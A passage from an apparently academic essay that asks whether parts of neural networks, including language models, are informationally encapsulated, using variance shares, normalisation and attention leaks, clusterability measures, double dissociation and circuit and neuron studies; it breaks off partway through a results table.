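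Using the total index also matters because the simpler first-order index averages over $D$ before measuring the effect of $O$, so it can miss outside influence that depends on $D$. Let $c = d \cdot o$, with the same independent values as before. Averaged over $d$, the output is 0 whatever $o$ is, so the first-order index of $o$ is 0. But for any fixed $d$, flipping $o$ reverses the output, so the outside share is 1. This component uses outside information as a switch. The share of 1 does not mean that the component ignores $d$, since flipping $d$ also reverses the output.

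The outside share also depends on how often each value occurs. If $d$ is $+1$ in 95% of the inputs, $3d$ has a variance of only 1.71, and the outside share of the first component rises from 0.1 to about 0.37, even though the component is the same. The outside share is also an average, so it can hide rare events. A component that outputs $3d$, but reverses the sign in one text out of 10,000 because of a certain phrase elsewhere in the text, has an outside share of about 0.0004, even though it is not encapsulated from that phrase. A report of a small outside share therefore needs to state the class of inputs, and a claim of strict encapsulation also needs to give the largest change that any $O$ in the class produced.

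### Whether the information was available

A component can pass the test for encapsulation merely because the network has not yet computed the information that the component is supposed to ignore. Suppose that a network does not compute whether a remark is sarcastic until layer 20. A neuron in layer 2 cannot use this information, so identical outputs for sarcastic and sincere remarks would not be evidence that the neuron is encapsulated. Similarly, the Müller-Lyer illusion is evidence for encapsulation only in viewers who know that the lines are equal.

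The working definition therefore needs an availability condition: the network must represent $O$ in upstream activations computed by the time the component runs. Otherwise, passing the test is not evidence of encapsulation. A component can also fail the test without having any information about $O$. Sarcastic and sincere remarks usually differ in their words, so a neuron in layer 2 may respond differently to them only because it responds to the word "brilliant". An experimenter who recorded only that the remark was sarcastic would wrongly attribute the failure to sarcasm.

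The most telling test is one in which $O$ is present in the very stream that the component reads. Only the component's weights can then keep it out, and it is possible to say how. Suppose that earlier layers encode $O$ by adding a multiple of some vector $u$ to the stream $h$. The component begins by multiplying the stream by a table of weights $W$. If $Wu = 0$, then

$$W(h + \alpha u) = Wh \quad \text{for every } \alpha,$$

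and the component gets the same result however strongly the stream encodes $O$. The information is present, but the component's weights remove it at the first step. If training had produced such weights, we could establish from the weights themselves that the component *cannot* use $O$, without having to infer this from a series of inputs on which it did not.

Some evidence suggests that transformers divide their stream in roughly this way. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate in language models, found that models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. One such subspace in GPT-2, an early language model, had only three dimensions. Channels like these could let one component receive a signal that another does not. But the finding concerns what later layers read, so it does not show that any component ignores a signal, as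 $Wu = 0$ requires.

### Leaks through normalisation and attention

Even perfect weights would not isolate a component in a standard transformer, because the network rescales the stream before the component reads it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, explains that this normalisation is there to stabilise and speed up training but remains active afterwards. In the simpler of the two common versions, the network divides each number in the stream at a position by the root mean square of all the numbers there, so each rescaled number depends on all the others.

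A component that reads only the first number in a two-number stream can still be affected by the second. If the stream is $(3, 1)$, the root mean square is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, and the component receives $3/2.24$, or about 1.34. If the second number changes from 1 to 4, the root mean square rises to about 3.54 and the component's input falls by more than a third, to about 0.85, even though the component gives the second number a weight of zero. The effect is smaller in a longer stream. In a stream of 1,000 numbers that all have a size of 1, changing one of them to 4 alters the rest by less than 1%. The leak also depends only on a number's size and not its sign, so changing the second number from 1 to $-1$ would leave the component's input unchanged.

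Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much ignoring this rescaling matters. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared two estimates of the head's direct effect on the network's final scores. One estimate removes the head's output and recomputes the final normalisation, while the other keeps the original scale. On 1,000 passages of text, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the effect, with a wide margin of error (30% to 66%). Removing a whole head is a much cruder change than altering one fact in a text, so the 49% is not an estimate of any component's outside share, but it does show that we can't assume the leak is negligible.

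Such a leak may or may not count as using outside information. A change of scale could be a meaningless side effect, like the migraine lights that Clarke excludes from cognitive penetration, but training may also have put the scale to use. An earlier study proposed that GPT-2 regulates its confidence with the help of normalisation, and Baroni and colleagues found that the "confidence neurons" involved are inactive in versions of the model without normalisation. The working definition counts every change in $c$, side effect or not, which makes it stricter than Fodor's notion. An experimenter who finds a small outside share can repeat the measurement with the scale frozen to see how much of it comes from normalisation.

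Transformers don't need this leak to work. Baroni and colleagues removed the changing scale from all four sizes of GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced it with a constant in one place at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement, because replacing it everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals, except on a few passages where the largest model became extremely overconfident. The method might work on larger models, but the experiments covered only GPT-2.

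Attention has a leak of its own. A head turns the match between its query and the key at each position $t'$ into a score $s_{t'}$, and then computes the attention weights with a function called softmax:

$$a_{t'} = \frac{e^{s_{t'}}}{\sum_{u} e^{s_{u}}}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every position that the head can attend to, so changing one score changes all the weights. For "The keys on the table", let $e^{s}$ be 16 at "keys" and 1 at each of the other four words. "Keys" then has an attention weight of $16/20$, or 0.8. If replacing "on" with "under" raises $e^{s}$ at that position from 1 to 5, the weight on "keys" falls to $16/24$, or about 0.67. The head now passes on a weaker plural signal, although "keys" is still plural. Adding words to the sentence has the same effect, because an exponential is never zero, so each new word increases the sum. A head could be immune to a particular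 fact if that fact changed none of its queries, keys or values, but it can't be immune to every difference between texts.

### Restrictions that come from the design

Some parts of some networks cannot use certain information, whatever their weights, because the designer left out the connection. For example, the causal mask in a language model prevents attention heads from reading later positions. At "keys", every component in every layer therefore has an outside share of exactly 0 with respect to the words that follow. Normalisation does not carry information back from those words either, because it works on each position separately.

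Passing the test in this way is meaningful only when the network processes text that a user has supplied. The network then works on all the positions at the same time, so by layer 5 the results of layer 4 already include information about the later words, and the mask keeps a head at "keys" from reading it. When the network writes the text itself, the later words do not exist yet, so the mask has no information to block.

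Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, have a similar restriction. A neuron in the first layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, called its receptive field, and nothing outside the patch can affect it. The restriction loosens with depth, because each neuron in the second layer takes input from several neurons in the first. If every layer uses three-by-three patches, a neuron in the tenth layer depends on a region 21 pixels wide. The restriction disappears if the network normalises over the whole image.

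A designer can also give parts of a network separate input pathways, so that one part never receives another part's input. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) worked out what this achieves in linear networks, whose neurons only multiply and add, so the whole course of training has an exact solution. Their smallest example has eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour. The network receives these three attributes, each as $+1$ or $-1$, and a label unique to each object. Some of its outputs depend on a single attribute, and others are specific to one object. They call a network systematic if it computes the attribute outputs from the attributes alone, which amounts to encapsulation from the labels.

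This isolation lets the network learn from fewer examples. It has to see all eight objects to learn the whole task, but four randomly chosen objects have a 91% chance of being enough for the attribute part alone.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that an ordinary, fully connected network never becomes systematic on any dataset of this type. A network with separate hidden layers for the two kinds of output doesn't either, if the part that produces the attribute outputs still receives the labels. A network becomes systematic only if it is separated completely, in its inputs as well as its outputs.

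Their equations also allow us to calculate the outside share. With three attributes and three copies of the label, a fully trained ordinary network computes an attribute output as

$$c = \tfrac{8}{11}\,d + \tfrac{3}{11}\,o,$$

where $d$ is the attribute in the description and $o$ is the same attribute of the object that the label names. In the training data the description and the label always agree, so there the outside share is 0, just as it was when $o$ always equalled $d$ in the toy example. If we pair descriptions with labels at random, it is $9/73$, or about 12%. Giving each kind of output its own hidden layer does not change this figure. More attributes do: with ten of them, the share falls below one part in 100,000. The proof that ordinary networks are never systematic is therefore about exact isolation, and in some cases the departure from it is tiny.

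The network gives weight to the label because the label helped to predict the answer in training. This suggests that, unless the design helps, training will seldom isolate a component from outside information that was useful for its job. Isolation from useless information should be more common, but it is less interesting. The Müller-Lyer illusion impressed Fodor because vision doesn't use the viewer's knowledge even though it is relevant.

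It is uncertain how far the result carries over to larger networks. Jarvis and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on pictures of three handwritten digits in a row, both to name each digit and to identify the number as a whole, from 0 to 999. Naming the digits generalised well to new pictures only when the two tasks had separate layers. But both sets of layers received the whole picture, so the experiment shows that tasks can interfere with each other and does not test the effect of separating their inputs. Complete separation also requires a designer who knows in advance which information belongs to which part, and nobody knows this for most of what a language model does.

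### Facts that an earlier layer retrieves

After the words "Marie Curie said that", a likely next word is "she", although the text does not state that Curie was a woman. Suppose that an MLP block in an early layer stores this fact in its weights and adds it to the stream at "Curie". A head then carries it to the last position, where a neuron uses it to favour "she" over "he". The fact could count as a dedicated input to the neuron or as outside information, and there are arguments for both.

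In Clarke's hierarchy, the output of one module is the input of the next. On this view the fact looks like an input, because the neuron receives it in the same way as everything else. Under Fodor's definition, the fact looks like outside information, because another part of the system stores it.

Whether the fact belongs in $D$ or $O$ depends on the component's job. The route by which the fact arrives can't decide this, since in a transformer almost everything arrives through the stream. If the neuron's job is to choose a pronoun that fits the person, it has to analyse the person's gender, so the experimenter should include gender in $D$ whether it comes from the text or from an earlier layer. If another component's job is to identify which noun is the subject of "said", Curie's gender is irrelevant to that job and belongs in $O$. That component is not encapsulated if its output changes with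 her gender. The same activation can thus be a dedicated input for one component and outside information for another.

A defender of encapsulation might treat the early block, the head and the neuron as a single circuit, so that the fact is in the circuit's own weights and counts as stored information. This is reasonable if the block serves only that circuit. But Clarke describes a module's database as dedicated to that module and typically to it alone, and the network may also use a fact about Curie to continue a biography or answer a question about Nobel prizes. A store that many components use is hard to assign to any one of them. If the defender keeps enlarging the component to include each new source, it will eventually be the whole network, with no information outside it for encapsulation to exclude.

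Timing also matters when the component is a circuit. A single neuron computes its output in one step, so nothing can reach it while it is working. But if a circuit runs from layer 5 to layer 15, a block outside the circuit may add a fact to the stream in layer 9, while the circuit is still running. On Clarke's account, this would be compatible with encapsulation if one module ended and another began at layer 9, since the fact would then only change the second module's input. The experimenter therefore has to state where a circuit begins and ends, and should count a fact that enters midway as outside information unless there was already some other reason to place a boundary there.

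## Why a cluster of connected neurons need not be encapsulated

An experimenter testing for encapsulation must first choose a part of the network to test. One option is a cluster, a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. A cluster need not be encapsulated, because the strength of a connection does not determine what information it carries. For example, a neuron can have 99% of its squared connection weight inside its own cluster even though information from outside the cluster causes 99% of the variance in its activation.

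### From weights to clusters

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used a procedure that later studies adapted. It first turns the network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each neuron becomes a node, and each connection between neurons in neighbouring layers becomes an edge. The edge is weighted by the absolute value of the connection's weight, so a strong negative connection counts as much as a strong positive one. In convolutional networks, the nodes are channels, sets of neurons that each apply one filter across the image.

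The next step is to score a division of the nodes into $k$ clusters, $X_1$ to $X_k$. The score is the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster $X_i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the edge weights at every neuron in the cluster, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice, once for each end. A low n-cut means little weight runs between clusters.

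Suppose that neurons $p$ and $q$ feed neurons $r$ and $s$. The connections from $p$ to $r$ and from $q$ to $s$ each have a weight of 3, the one from $p$ to $s$ has a weight of 1, and the one from $q$ to $r$ has a weight of $-1$. If we put $p$ with $r$ and $q$ with $s$, each cluster has a volume of 8, and edges with a total absolute weight of 2 leave it. The n-cut is $2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5$. If we put $p$ with $s$ and $q$ with $r$ instead, the n-cut rises to 1.5. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives roughly the share of edge weight that crosses a boundary, which is a quarter for the better division.

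Even a small network has too many possible divisions to score them all, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method called spectral clustering. Let $M$ be the matrix of edge weights, and let $T$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the total edge weight at each neuron. The method computes the $k$ eigenvectors of $T^{-1}(T-M)$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and neurons with strong connections to each other tend to get similar numbers. A neuron's $k$ numbers serve as its coordinates, and the $k$-means algorithm groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

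Almost any uneven set of weights will form clusters to some degree. Filan and colleagues tested whether training had arranged the weights in clusters by shuffling the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and clustering the shuffled networks too. They called a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut was lower than those of its shuffled versions.

Many of the networks passed. Filan and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits or clothing and pruned some of them, removing 90% of the weights, which lowered the n-cut. Dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, lowered it both in absolute terms and relative to the shuffled networks. Several large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. Mid-sized convolutional networks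 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, were typically no more clusterable than their shuffled versions unless the training included both dropout and pruning.

Casper, Hod and colleagues, in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, described image networks as often "highly clusterable". That is true relative to shuffled networks, but much of the weight still crosses between clusters. For pruned digit networks trained with dropout and divided into four clusters, the average n-cut was 1.840, against 2.039 after shuffling, which means that about 46% of the edge weight crossed a boundary, compared with 51% by chance. With ten clusters, the figures were about 67% and 74%. In both cases, all ten trained networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffled versions, so the difference is real, but a cluster is not isolated when about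 half or more of its connection weight leads to other clusters.

One of the experiments came close to testing encapsulation. Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently, so they made pictures of two digits side by side. In one task, both digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits differed at random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. In the addition task, the neurons that process the left digit can do so without input from those that process the right one. Networks trained on addition were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions than networks trained on naming, though not in absolute terms. But the experiment measured only weights, not whether any group of neurons gave the same output when the other digit changed.

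### What the clusters do

A cluster in the graph may not have its own function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for two signs of such a function, which they called importance and coherence. They derived some clusters from the weights, as before, and others from correlations between the neurons' activations. They then compared the part of each cluster that lay in a single layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

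A group of neurons is important if the network becomes less accurate without it. An unusually large number of clusters were more important than the random groups, but among the ImageNet networks, the average cluster was more important than a random group in VGG-16 and not in ResNet18.

A group is coherent if its neurons respond to related features. To measure this, Hod and colleagues generated an image that activated all of a group's neurons as strongly as possible, and recorded how strongly the neurons responded. Clusters scored better than random groups fairly consistently, so their neurons seem to have something in common. It does not seem to be a category of object, because removing a cluster tended to spread the damage across categories more evenly than removing a random group did.

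Filan's later dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), described modularity as having two components, structural separation and functional specialisation. Clustering measures the first, and importance and coherence indirectly measure the second. Encapsulation differs from both. Importance concerns how the rest of the network depends on a group of neurons, not what information the group uses. Coherence concerns what the group responds to, but it does not require the neurons to be insensitive to anything. If every neuron in a group responded to both wheels and the colour of the sky, one image of a wheel against the right sky would activate them all, and the group would count as coherent.

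### Training a network to form clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler measure. For a single table of weights $W$, which connects one layer to the next, they computed the share of squared weight that lies within clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

If no weight crosses between clusters, $C$ is 1. With $k$ clusters and randomly arranged weights, it is about $1/k$. Golechha and colleagues adapted the spectral method to divide a layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into two clusters and got a $C$ of 0.6, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. They described the clusters as highly enmeshed and got similar results with Pythia-70m, a small language model.

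They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded a higher $C$. They fixed the clusters beforehand, usually as four equal blocks of neurons, and training moved the weights into them. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) perfectly, with all its components completely clustered.

In the CIFAR-10 network, training for clusters made circuits smaller. To find a minimal circuit for each category, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to recognising it. The ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the clustered network's. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters were connections lost between clusters, too few to account for this difference, so the training must have reorganised the circuits more widely.

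The added training term did not make the clusters more specialised. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster could recognise trucks without the other three, which failed at trucks without it. But clusters in the ordinary network also specialised in particular categories. When Golechha and colleagues trained a larger language model, Gemma, on questions about chemistry, they found hardly any specialisation by topic with or without the term, and the clustered version performed worse. They concluded that the clusters did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability, perhaps because the measure works at the wrong level of detail.

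Even a $C$ of 1 does not guarantee encapsulation, because $C$ describes only one table of weights. Suppose that no weight crosses between clusters from layer 4 to layer 5. A neuron in layer 5 then has incoming weights only from its own cluster in layer 4, but the first four layers may have mixed information about the whole input into that cluster, so the neuron can depend on anything in the input. A $C$ of 1 would guarantee encapsulation if the same clusters ran through the whole network, including its inputs, since this would amount to the complete separation that Jarvis and colleagues found necessary in linear networks.

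### Two neurons that the score gets wrong

The score can also mislead within a single layer, in either direction, as two constructed cases show.

In the first case, a neuron adds up 99 inputs from its own cluster and one from another cluster:

$$c = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{99} + z.$$

Every weight is 1, so the squared weights within the cluster sum to 99 and the share within the cluster is $99/100$, or 0.99. (The share is the same for absolute weights, the kind that the normalised cut uses.) Let $x_1$ to $x_{99}$ carry the neuron's dedicated inputs and let $z$ carry outside information, all independent of each other. Each $x_i$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, and $z$ has a standard deviation of 10. The 99 dedicated inputs contribute a variance of $99 \times 0.1^2 = 0.99$, and $z$ contributes $10^2 = 100$. The outside share, the fraction of variance that remains when the dedicated inputs are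 fixed, is

$$\frac{100}{100.99} \approx 0.99.$$

The neuron scores almost perfectly but is hardly encapsulated, because a weight measures how much a neuron multiplies a signal, not how much that signal varies.

The numbers are less contrived than they may look, because the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. Suppose that $z$ comes from a neuron that, like many, turns negative sums into zero. We could divide everything that feeds into that neuron by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10 without changing anything the network computes. The standard deviation of $z$ would then be 1 and its weight 10, so the share of squared weight within the cluster would fall from 0.99 to $99/199$, or about 0.50. The outside share would still be 99%. Filan and colleagues were aware that scores can mislead, and normalised the weights when they trained networks for clusterability. Weighting each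 squared weight by the variance of its input would fix this case completely, but not the next one.

In the second case, a neuron reads from two clusters with equal weights:

$$c = a + b,$$

where $a$ comes from the neuron's own cluster and $b$ from the other. Half of the squared weight lies within the cluster, so the score is 0.5, no better than chance for two clusters. But $a$ and $b$ are both copies of the same dedicated input $d$. The output is always $2d$, and once $d$ is fixed nothing is left to vary. The outside share is 0.

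This neuron is encapsulated even though removing the other cluster would halve its output, because the other cluster gives it only information that it also gets from its own cluster. Encapsulation restricts what information a component can use, not how many sources it comes from. If the two copies of that information differed on some unusual inputs, the neuron could fail the test there, so the result holds only for inputs on which they agree.

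Real networks probably fall between these extremes. Weight and influence may well go together on average, but a high score does not show that a particular cluster is encapsulated. There is some direct evidence that weight and influence do not always go together. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) cites a 2021 study by Béna and Goodman, which found that even extremely sparse connections between parts of a network do not always keep their functions separate.

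### Grouping neurons by what drives them

Lange and colleagues ignored the weights and grouped neurons by what they do. There are two ways to decide whether two neurons do similar things. Upstream measures compare how the neurons respond to inputs, for example whether their activations rise and fall together across a set of pictures, or whether both are sensitive to the same pixels. Downstream measures compare how the neurons affect the network's outputs or errors.

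One study trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, kept the 249 that learned the task reasonably well, and clustered each hidden layer using four upstream and four downstream measures. The upstream measures largely agreed with each other, as did the downstream ones, but neurons in the same upstream cluster unexpectedly often fell into different downstream clusters. Untrained networks had the same mismatch, and training reduced it only slightly.

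Encapsulation concerns what can affect a component, so grouping neurons by what affects them (upstream) is closer to it than grouping them by what they affect (downstream). Two neurons might both raise the score for "7", and so fall in the same downstream group, even though one responds only to a horizontal stroke and the other to the entire picture.

Neurons that are driven by the same inputs may still be driven by many inputs. Suppose one neuron outputs $d + o$ and another outputs $2(d + o)$, where $d$ is the dedicated input of both, $o$ is outside information, and the two are independent with equal variance. The neurons are perfectly correlated and sensitive to exactly the same inputs, so any upstream measure that corrects for their size will group them together. Yet half of each neuron's variance comes from outside information. To test for encapsulation, we would have to check whether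 $o$ affects either neuron, rather than whether it affects both alike.

The study also casts doubt on what clustering measures. Dropout increased networks' modularity scores more than any other form of regularisation tested, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would make networks less modular by spreading each function over many neurons. It had made neurons within a cluster into near-copies of one another, perhaps as backups for when training switched some of them off. Lange and colleagues remark that this has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module, and suggest that it may also explain why Filan and colleagues found dropout networks more clusterable. If so, some of the clusters in those networks reflect redundancy, which does not keep outside information out.

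There may also be a good reason why networks do not separate their functions more sharply. Lange and colleagues point out that knowing *what* an object is helps in finding *where* it is in a cluttered scene, and vice versa. A network that isolated the two tasks could not use one to help with the other.

### Measuring information instead of weights

The graph that Filan and colleagues built from the weights also omits biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. A neuron with a large enough negative bias never activates, so it can have strong edges to every cluster in the graph and still pass on no information. An informal proposal for a better measure is therefore based on the information that parts of a network send each other, and combines information theory with causal inference.

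Mutual information, the obvious quantity to use, measures how much we learn about one group's activations by observing another's. It can be high even when the groups exchange no information. Suppose a network counts the ducks in a picture with one group of neurons and the shadows with another, and the two groups are entirely separate. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts will go up and down together, and the mutual information between the groups will be high.

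The proposed remedy is to intervene. The experimenter sets the activation of group $B$ to a value $b$ that it often takes, whatever the current input is, and records how group $C$ responds. If $P(b)$ is how often $B$ normally takes that value, the information that $B$ sends to $C$ is

$$\sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(b))\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid \mathrm{do}(b))}{P(c)}.$$

The symbol $\mathrm{do}(b)$ means that the experimenter has set $B$ to $b$ rather than observed it. In the duck example, setting the duck-counting neurons to a count of five leaves the shadow count unchanged, so the measure is correctly 0. The plan was then to search for the division of the network whose parts exchange the least information. At the time of the proposal, the only check was a thought experiment about coin tosses, and how to choose values for $B$ was undecided.

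This measure is much closer to encapsulation than any score based on weights. It tests whether one part of a network affects another, which is the relation between two systems that Clarke uses to define encapsulation. It gives the right result for a neuron with strong connections but no activity, and rescaling does not affect it.

However, the formula averages over everything else in the input, so like the first-order index it can miss outside information that works as a switch. If $B$ carries $o$ and $C$ outputs $d \cdot o$, as in the earlier example, $C$ outputs $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half whatever value the experimenter gives $B$, so the measure is 0. Computing the information separately for each value of $d$ and then taking the mean should fix this.

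Even after this repair, the measure does not distinguish between kinds of information. It can show that $B$ sends two bits to $C$, but not whether those bits belong to $C$'s task. To determine that, an experimenter still has to specify in advance which inputs are dedicated to the task and which information counts as outside it.

### Clusters as candidates

Clustering can still help researchers decide which components to test. Hod and colleagues presented their methods as a way to screen a network for groups of neurons that deserve closer study. A large network has far more possible groups than anyone could examine, and a cluster is at least a reasonable guess. Training for clusterability may also help, since smaller circuits have fewer parts to check.

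The weights can also set a limit on some influences. If a neuron receives weights $w_j$ from neurons in other clusters, and the activation of each of those neurons varies over a range of at most $r_j$, then together they can change the neuron's sum by at most

$$\sum_j |w_j|\, r_j.$$

When this total is tiny, other clusters cannot have a large direct effect on the neuron for any input within those ranges. But this limit covers only what other clusters send in that one step, and the neuron's own cluster may already contain outside information.

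Another advantage of clustering neurons by their weights alone is that the boundaries are set before anyone tests the network's responses, so they cannot be adjusted to suit the result. In the network that adds two digits, for example, an experimenter could take the cluster with the strongest connections to the left half of the picture and define the left digit as its dedicated input and the right digit as outside information. The experimenter could then change the right digit and check whether the cluster's output changes.

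A search limited to clusters of neurons would miss the neuron that reads two copies of its dedicated input, because half of that neuron's weight comes from elsewhere. It would also miss any candidate that is a direction or subspace spread across many neurons, the kind Saha and colleagues looked for.

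## Why a specialised part need not be encapsulated

Clustering starts from a network's connections, but many researchers start from its abilities. They call a part specialised if the network needs it for one kind of task but not for others. Such a part is a module in the broad sense, because it has a job of its own, but it need not be encapsulated. Specialisation depends on the part's effects on later components and the final output, while encapsulation depends on what can affect the part from upstream.

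### Double dissociation

The classic evidence for specialisation is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one task and spares a second, while damage to another part does the reverse. For example, some patients with brain damage cannot recognise faces, and in 1997 Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann described a person who recognised faces normally but had trouble with objects and reading. Both halves are needed because if damage only impaired arithmetic and spared reading, arithmetic might just be the harder task, which almost any damage would affect first. Saha and colleagues call double dissociation the "gold standard" for establishing modularity.

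A part can pass this test and still respond to everything in the text. Suppose that a neuron chooses between "is" and "are" in phrases like "The keys on the table". Let $d$ be $+1$ if the first noun is plural and $-1$ if it is singular. Let $o_1$ to $o_9$ be nine outside facts, such as the topic and the writer's tone, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and all independent. The neuron computes

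$$c = 10d + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_9,$$

and the network writes "are" if $c$ is positive. The outside facts add up to at most 9, so the verb is always right. If nothing else in the network reads this neuron, removing it ruins the choice of verb and leaves arithmetic alone. With a second neuron that serves only arithmetic, the double dissociation is perfect. Yet flipping all nine outside facts can move $c$ by 18, almost as much as the 20 from changing the noun's number. The outside share is only $9/109$, or about 8%, because the nine facts seldom all point the same way.

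The opposite case is a neuron that computes $c = d$ and so represents only the number of the first noun. Suppose that later components use it to choose the verb, choose between "it" and "they" in the next sentence, and make an adjective plural in a French translation. Its outside share is 0, but a search for specialised parts would probably miss it because removing it impairs all three tasks. Fodor's parser is somewhat similar. It has one job, but a person who lost it would have trouble with recipes, jokes and contracts.

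Double dissociation does provide a little evidence about what a part draws on. If a task survives the removal of part B, the part responsible for that task can work without B's information. Stokes and Bergeron made the converse point, arguing that parts which rely on each other's information may fail together. But a part that can work without some information may still be able to use it. The first neuron above, for example, responds to all nine outside facts, although it would select the right verb without any of them.

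### Masks over the weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) presented an early method for finding parts of a network by their function. They froze the weights of a trained network and trained a mask of ones and zeros, which keeps or deletes each weight, to preserve performance on one chosen task with as few weights as possible. The surviving weights are the module for that task. Inverting the mask deletes those weights and shows what the network can do without them.

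Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add each of two pairs of numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The networks learned addition twice, in separate weights, although the same weights could have served for both pairs. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several time steps, deleting the weights for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair from 100% to 2% and left accuracy on the second pair at 100%. Deleting the weights for the second pair had the reverse effect. A double dissociation can therefore separate two copies of the same function. The researchers concluded that whether two operations share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

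In one version of the experiment, the LSTM received both pairs together. With all other weights deleted, the first adder still got every sum right, so the second pair never changed its answer. This is closer to a test of encapsulation than the deletion experiment, but deleting the other weights also removed any that might have carried the second pair into the first adder. The result therefore doesn't show whether the adder was encapsulated within the intact network. Using the second pair also wouldn't have helped the network compute the first sum, so there was no reason to expect it to affect the answer.

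The errors a network makes after weights are deleted may be more informative than its loss of accuracy, which alone would be compatible with many explanations. Csordás and colleagues also found weights in image networks that mattered for only one category of object. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also have blue backgrounds. This suggests that the remaining weights respond to the background.

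### Circuits for linguistic form

Later researchers used circuits to apply the same idea to language models. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) started from the claim that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions for reasoning and other kinds of thought. They chose five tasks that concern linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word ("one trult", "two trults"). Five other tasks used language for a further purpose, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box.

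They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task in each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when every connection outside the circuit carried activations from a contrasting input. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks of linguistic form, 0.11 between two of the other tasks, and 0.11 between tasks from different groups. The circuits for form tasks therefore overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the circuits for other tasks, and the results showed no sign of a single language network.

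Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for linguistic form did better on other form tasks than on the remaining tasks, and circuits for the remaining tasks also did better within their own group. Two circuits can apparently do similar work with few connections in common, so how specialised a model appears depends on whether we compare its circuits' connections or their performance across tasks.

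Their method does not show that a circuit is encapsulated, even though the circuit has to work while everything around it carries activations from another input. For "The keys on the cabinet", that other input is "The key on the cabinet". Connections outside the circuit therefore still carry correct information about the cabinet, and would do the same for the topic and tone of any surrounding text. Only information about the number of keys has to come through the circuit. The circuit could preserve 100% of the performance and still respond to everything the two inputs have in common.

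### Specialised neurons in large language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much clearer specialisation by looking at individual neurons. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They matched each domain to a network in the human brain. Each task consisted of minimal pairs, which are nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, a model had to complete "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", or say how someone feels after winning a competition and after losing it. The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters.

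To rank the neurons in the MLP blocks, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. A neuron's score for a minimal pair is

$$(z - z')\,g,$$

where $z$ is its activation on the original input, $z'$ is its activation on the alternative, and $g$ is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change in the neuron. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured overlap in the same way as Hanna and colleagues, but with neurons in place of connections. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm that received only the overlaps recovered the four domains fairly well, with an agreement score of 0.78 (chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1).

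They then tested whether the neurons mattered for other tasks. For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, they took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on the other. During that run, they replaced the activations of those neurons with the values from the second task's alternative input. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The effect varied considerably between domains:

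| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost in same domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
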